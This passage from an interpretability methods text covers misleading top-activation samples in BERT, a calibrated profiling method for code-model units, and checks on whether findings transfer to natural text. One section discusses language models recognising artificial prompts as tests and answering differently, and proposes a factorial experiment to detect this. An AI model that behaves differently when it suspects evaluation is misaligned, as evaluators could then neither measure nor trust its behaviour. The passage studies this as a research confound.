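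To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found one in 80% of the sets chosen using individual units, 82% of the sets chosen using random directions (arbitrary weighted sums of the 768 numbers), and 14% of the sets chosen at random. A clear pattern among a unit's top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the unit has a special role. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four collections.

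They propose three causes. First, the collections occupy different regions of activation space, and a linear classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from. Second, within each region, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so sentences on the same topic form a cluster. Third, annotators may see patterns that are not there, and some found them far more often than others.

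An invented example with two units shows how regions and clusters combine. Suppose Quora questions about songs have activations near (3, 5) and Wikipedia sentences with dates have activations near (3, −5). If no other sentence in either dataset has a first activation above 2, song questions will top the Quora list for the first unit and sentences with dates will top the Wikipedia list. Yet the first unit does not distinguish songs from dates, and moving along its axis need not make a sentence more like either.

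Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five bands by a unit's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from band to band. In any one collection, 23–30% of the combinations of unit and word showed such a trend, but only 1.6% showed the same trend in all four. That share is small, but far larger than it would be if the collections were unrelated. They call a direction global if its meaning holds everywhere and dataset-level if it holds only in one collection's region.

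The sentences with the highest activations are a particularly risky sample. The curve-detector researchers avoided part of the problem by examining photographs from across the range of activations, although a full range from one collection can still mislead. Controlled sentences would help. A researcher could take sentences about football, songs and war, add a date to the beginning of half of them, and see whether unit 221 responds to the date regardless of the sentence's subject.

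### Drawing the surroundings from real code

A template fixes the surroundings of a concept, and circuits found with one template may fail on another. Natural text varies the surroundings, but the researcher does not control how. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, tries to combine the advantages of both by fixing the concept and sampling everything else by written rules based on a large corpus.

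Wilam studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for computer code, using constructs of the programming language Python. One is the "for" loop, which repeats some instructions for each item in a list. The method has five steps:

1. Generate 720 prompts that contain a "for" loop (set A). They use eight forms of loop, each in 90 different surroundings, with names and numbers drawn at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files.
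2. Generate 720 prompts in which "for" has another role (set B). It may be inside a comment or a piece of quoted text, or part of a name. It may also belong to a comprehension, a compact way to build a list.
3. Generate ordinary code without regard to any construct (set C), and measure each unit's average activation and spread there. Do this separately for 20 kinds of position, defined by the type of token and how far into the prompt it comes.
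4. Record each unit's activation at the word "for" in sets A and B, convert it to the unit's own scale, and subtract the average for B from the average for A.
5. Draw sets A and B again, with the same eight forms of loop but new surroundings, and repeat the calculation to see how much the result changes.

The conversion in step 4 is

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the activation, and μ and σ are the average and spread for that kind of position in set C. Suppose a unit with a σ of 0.25 has an average activation of 0.9 in loops and 0.4 when "for" has another role. If the positions are of the same kind, the difference is 0.5/0.25 = 2, so the unit responds to the loop by two of its ordinary spreads more than to the word alone. The list of these differences for all 147,456 units is the profile of the "for" loop.

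Wilam measures the distance between two profiles as

d = √(2(1 − cos))

where cos is their cosine similarity. Across 188 constructs, the median similarity between the two draws was 0.986, which gives a distance of about 0.17. The distance between the draws serves as the unit of noise for judging any other change in that construct's profile. Wilam also ran further checks, some of which needed data that was available for only a few constructs.

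| Check | Constructs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels of sets A and B | 31 | The real profile was at least 7.2 times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones |
| Use fewer prompts | 31 | Half of the constructs needed no more than 56 of the 720 prompts for a similarity of 0.99 to the full result; "for" needed 120 |
| Lengthen the prompts | 31 | The median share of units sensitive to length was 2.4%, but it was 49% for "for" |
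| Change the mix of surroundings | 188 | The profile typically moved about 2.3 times as far as between two draws |
| Compare the other constructs near the target in A and B | 8 | The difference exceeded the planned limit for all eight |

The shuffled labels are good evidence that the profiles reflect a real difference between the sets, but the last two checks show how hard it is to isolate the construct itself. The code surrounding "for" loops differed between sets A and B, and correcting for this moved the profile by almost three times the noise, without changing which units Wilam would name as the main ones. For the "with" statement, the correction moved the profile by 5.5 times the noise and changed the list of main units.

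Changing the mix required no new prompts, because Wilam had recorded how each one was made. For example, suppose a unit's average is 0.2 for loops at the top level of a program and 0.8 for loops inside a function. If the two kinds are equally common, the overall average is 0.5. If only 10% of loops are at the top level, it is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. When the mix changed, the profiles of all but four of the 188 constructs moved by at least one unit of noise. A profile therefore describes a construct in a stated mix of surroundings, and a researcher who used a different mix might name different units.

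A template with only unindented loops would have missed many of the units in OpenCoder that respond to indented ones. The model represents "for" at the start of an indented line and at the start of an unindented one as different tokens. When Wilam selected the 5% of units with the largest differences for each kind of line, the two selections shared only 49% of their units, while repeated draws for the same kind of line shared about 84%. Loops and comprehensions, which use "for" in different roles, shared about a quarter.

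Wilam also tested whether the selected units matter to the output by setting them to zero. For 14 of 16 constructs, this harmed predictions of tokens determined by grammar more than setting the same number of random units to zero did. However, many of the units were selected for several constructs, so removing them may harm the processing of code in general. Removing the units selected for a different construct would be a better control.

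The most important gap is that the method has not yet been compared with real code. Its rates come from real programs, but the programs it generates are artificial, including the "ordinary" code in set C. One generated loop runs over "closing_brace_pos_store.closing_brace_pos" and names each item "newpath". Programmers usually choose names that fit together, such as "line" for each item in a file. Drawing names separately can reproduce how common each one is but lose the relationships between them, which a language model may well use. Set A also departs from the corpus by dividing its prompts equally among three levels of padding and among three places where code can stand (the top level, a function or a method).

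Wilam also left several comparisons for later. The alternative mix of surroundings was also artificial, not the mix in natural code. Both draws used the same eight forms of loop, so the unit of noise leaves out the variation that other forms would add. The prompts were short, with a median of 55 tokens, and all the results come from one model. A direct test would collect "for" loops from programs written after the model's training, calculate their profile in the same way, and compare its distance from the generated profile with the noise between draws.

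### Prompts that look like tests

A capable language model, unlike an image classifier, may recognise an artificial prompt as a test and answer it differently from an ordinary request on the same subject. Its training text may include benchmarks, psychology papers and articles about testing AI, and developers train many models to answer sensitive questions carefully. Unlike with the famous illusions, this can happen even if the model has not seen the stimulus before, because a new prompt can look like a test if it is short and tidy or mentions an applicant's race for no obvious reason.

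Changing only a name does not solve this problem. If both versions look equally like a test, the comparison is fair, but it measures the name's effect under test conditions, which could be larger or smaller than its effect in ordinary use. In the hiring experiment, racial differences grew when the researchers added a real company's description. This could be because the models had recognized the simpler prompts as tests, but the description also changed the decision that the models had to make.

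A factorial experiment could separate these explanations. Suppose the difference between two groups of names is 1 percentage point with a simple prompt and 6 points with a realistic one. The researcher adds a sentence to the realistic prompt saying that the application is part of an evaluation, and adds an equally long, irrelevant sentence in a control condition. If the difference falls to 2 points with the first sentence and stays at 6 with the second, the model probably behaves differently when the prompt indicates that it is being tested. The researcher should try several wordings, since a phrase such as "fairness evaluation" might also act as an instruction to be fair.

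Asking the model whether a prompt is a test provides weaker evidence. A correct answer shows that the model can tell when asked, but not that this affected its earlier decision. Recognizing a test could also affect the decision without appearing in the model's written reasoning, as race did in the hiring experiment. A researcher could use a linear probe to look for the distinction in the activations, but would first have to match tests and ordinary requests for length, wording and subject, then check whether altering the pattern the probe finds changes the difference between names.

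### Checking whether a finding transfers

Suppose an experiment with matched words in templates has found a direction in a language model's activations that seems to carry negative valence. Moving the activations along it makes the model rate sentences as gloomier. The researcher wants to know whether the same holds for restaurant reviews and news reports, and could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the expected effect and its size before looking at the natural texts, along with the main rival explanation, such as word frequency.
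2. Collect reviews and reports that played no part in finding the direction, and have people rate their valence. Include texts from the whole range of activations, and some for which the explanations predict different results, such as grim passages made of common words.
3. In each collection separately, test whether the activations and the model's ratings follow valence after allowing for length and word frequency.
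4. Rewrite some of the texts so that only their valence changes, and paraphrase others without changing it as a baseline.
5. Alter the direction while the model processes the original texts, and compare the result with an equally large change in an unrelated direction.
6. If a prediction fails, add properties of natural text to the templates one at a time, such as longer passages or mixed emotions, until the original result changes.

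The fourth step is to partly control natural material. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* (2022), a study of brain responses, similarly suggests measuring how often properties occur together in such material, and perhaps altering it to separate them.

| Result on natural texts | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| All the predictions hold in both collections | The finding applies to reviews and news reports, though it might not apply to poems |
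| The ratings follow valence, but rewriting the texts has no effect | The model responds to something that accompanies valence, or the rewriting left other negative cues in place |
| Rewriting changes the ratings, but altering the direction does not | The model uses valence, but other directions carry it in these texts |
| The predictions hold in only one collection | The direction has this meaning only for some kinds of text |
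| The effects are in the expected direction but much smaller | Other cues influence the ratings too, or valence varies less in these texts than in the templates |
| The direction is also active for texts that are not negative | It has a second function that the templates could not reveal |
| No effect appears | The original result depended on the templates, or the new test was too weak to detect the effect |

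The researcher can distinguish the two explanations in the last row by putting some of the original template sentences into natural passages. If the effect still does not appear, either the surrounding text suppresses it or the measurements are too noisy. The width of the confidence interval helps tell which. If the researcher predicted a rating difference of 1.5 points from the template results, an interval from −0.3 to 0.4 contradicts the prediction. An interval from −2.0 to 2.5 includes both 1.5 and zero, so the researcher needs more texts before drawing a conclusion.
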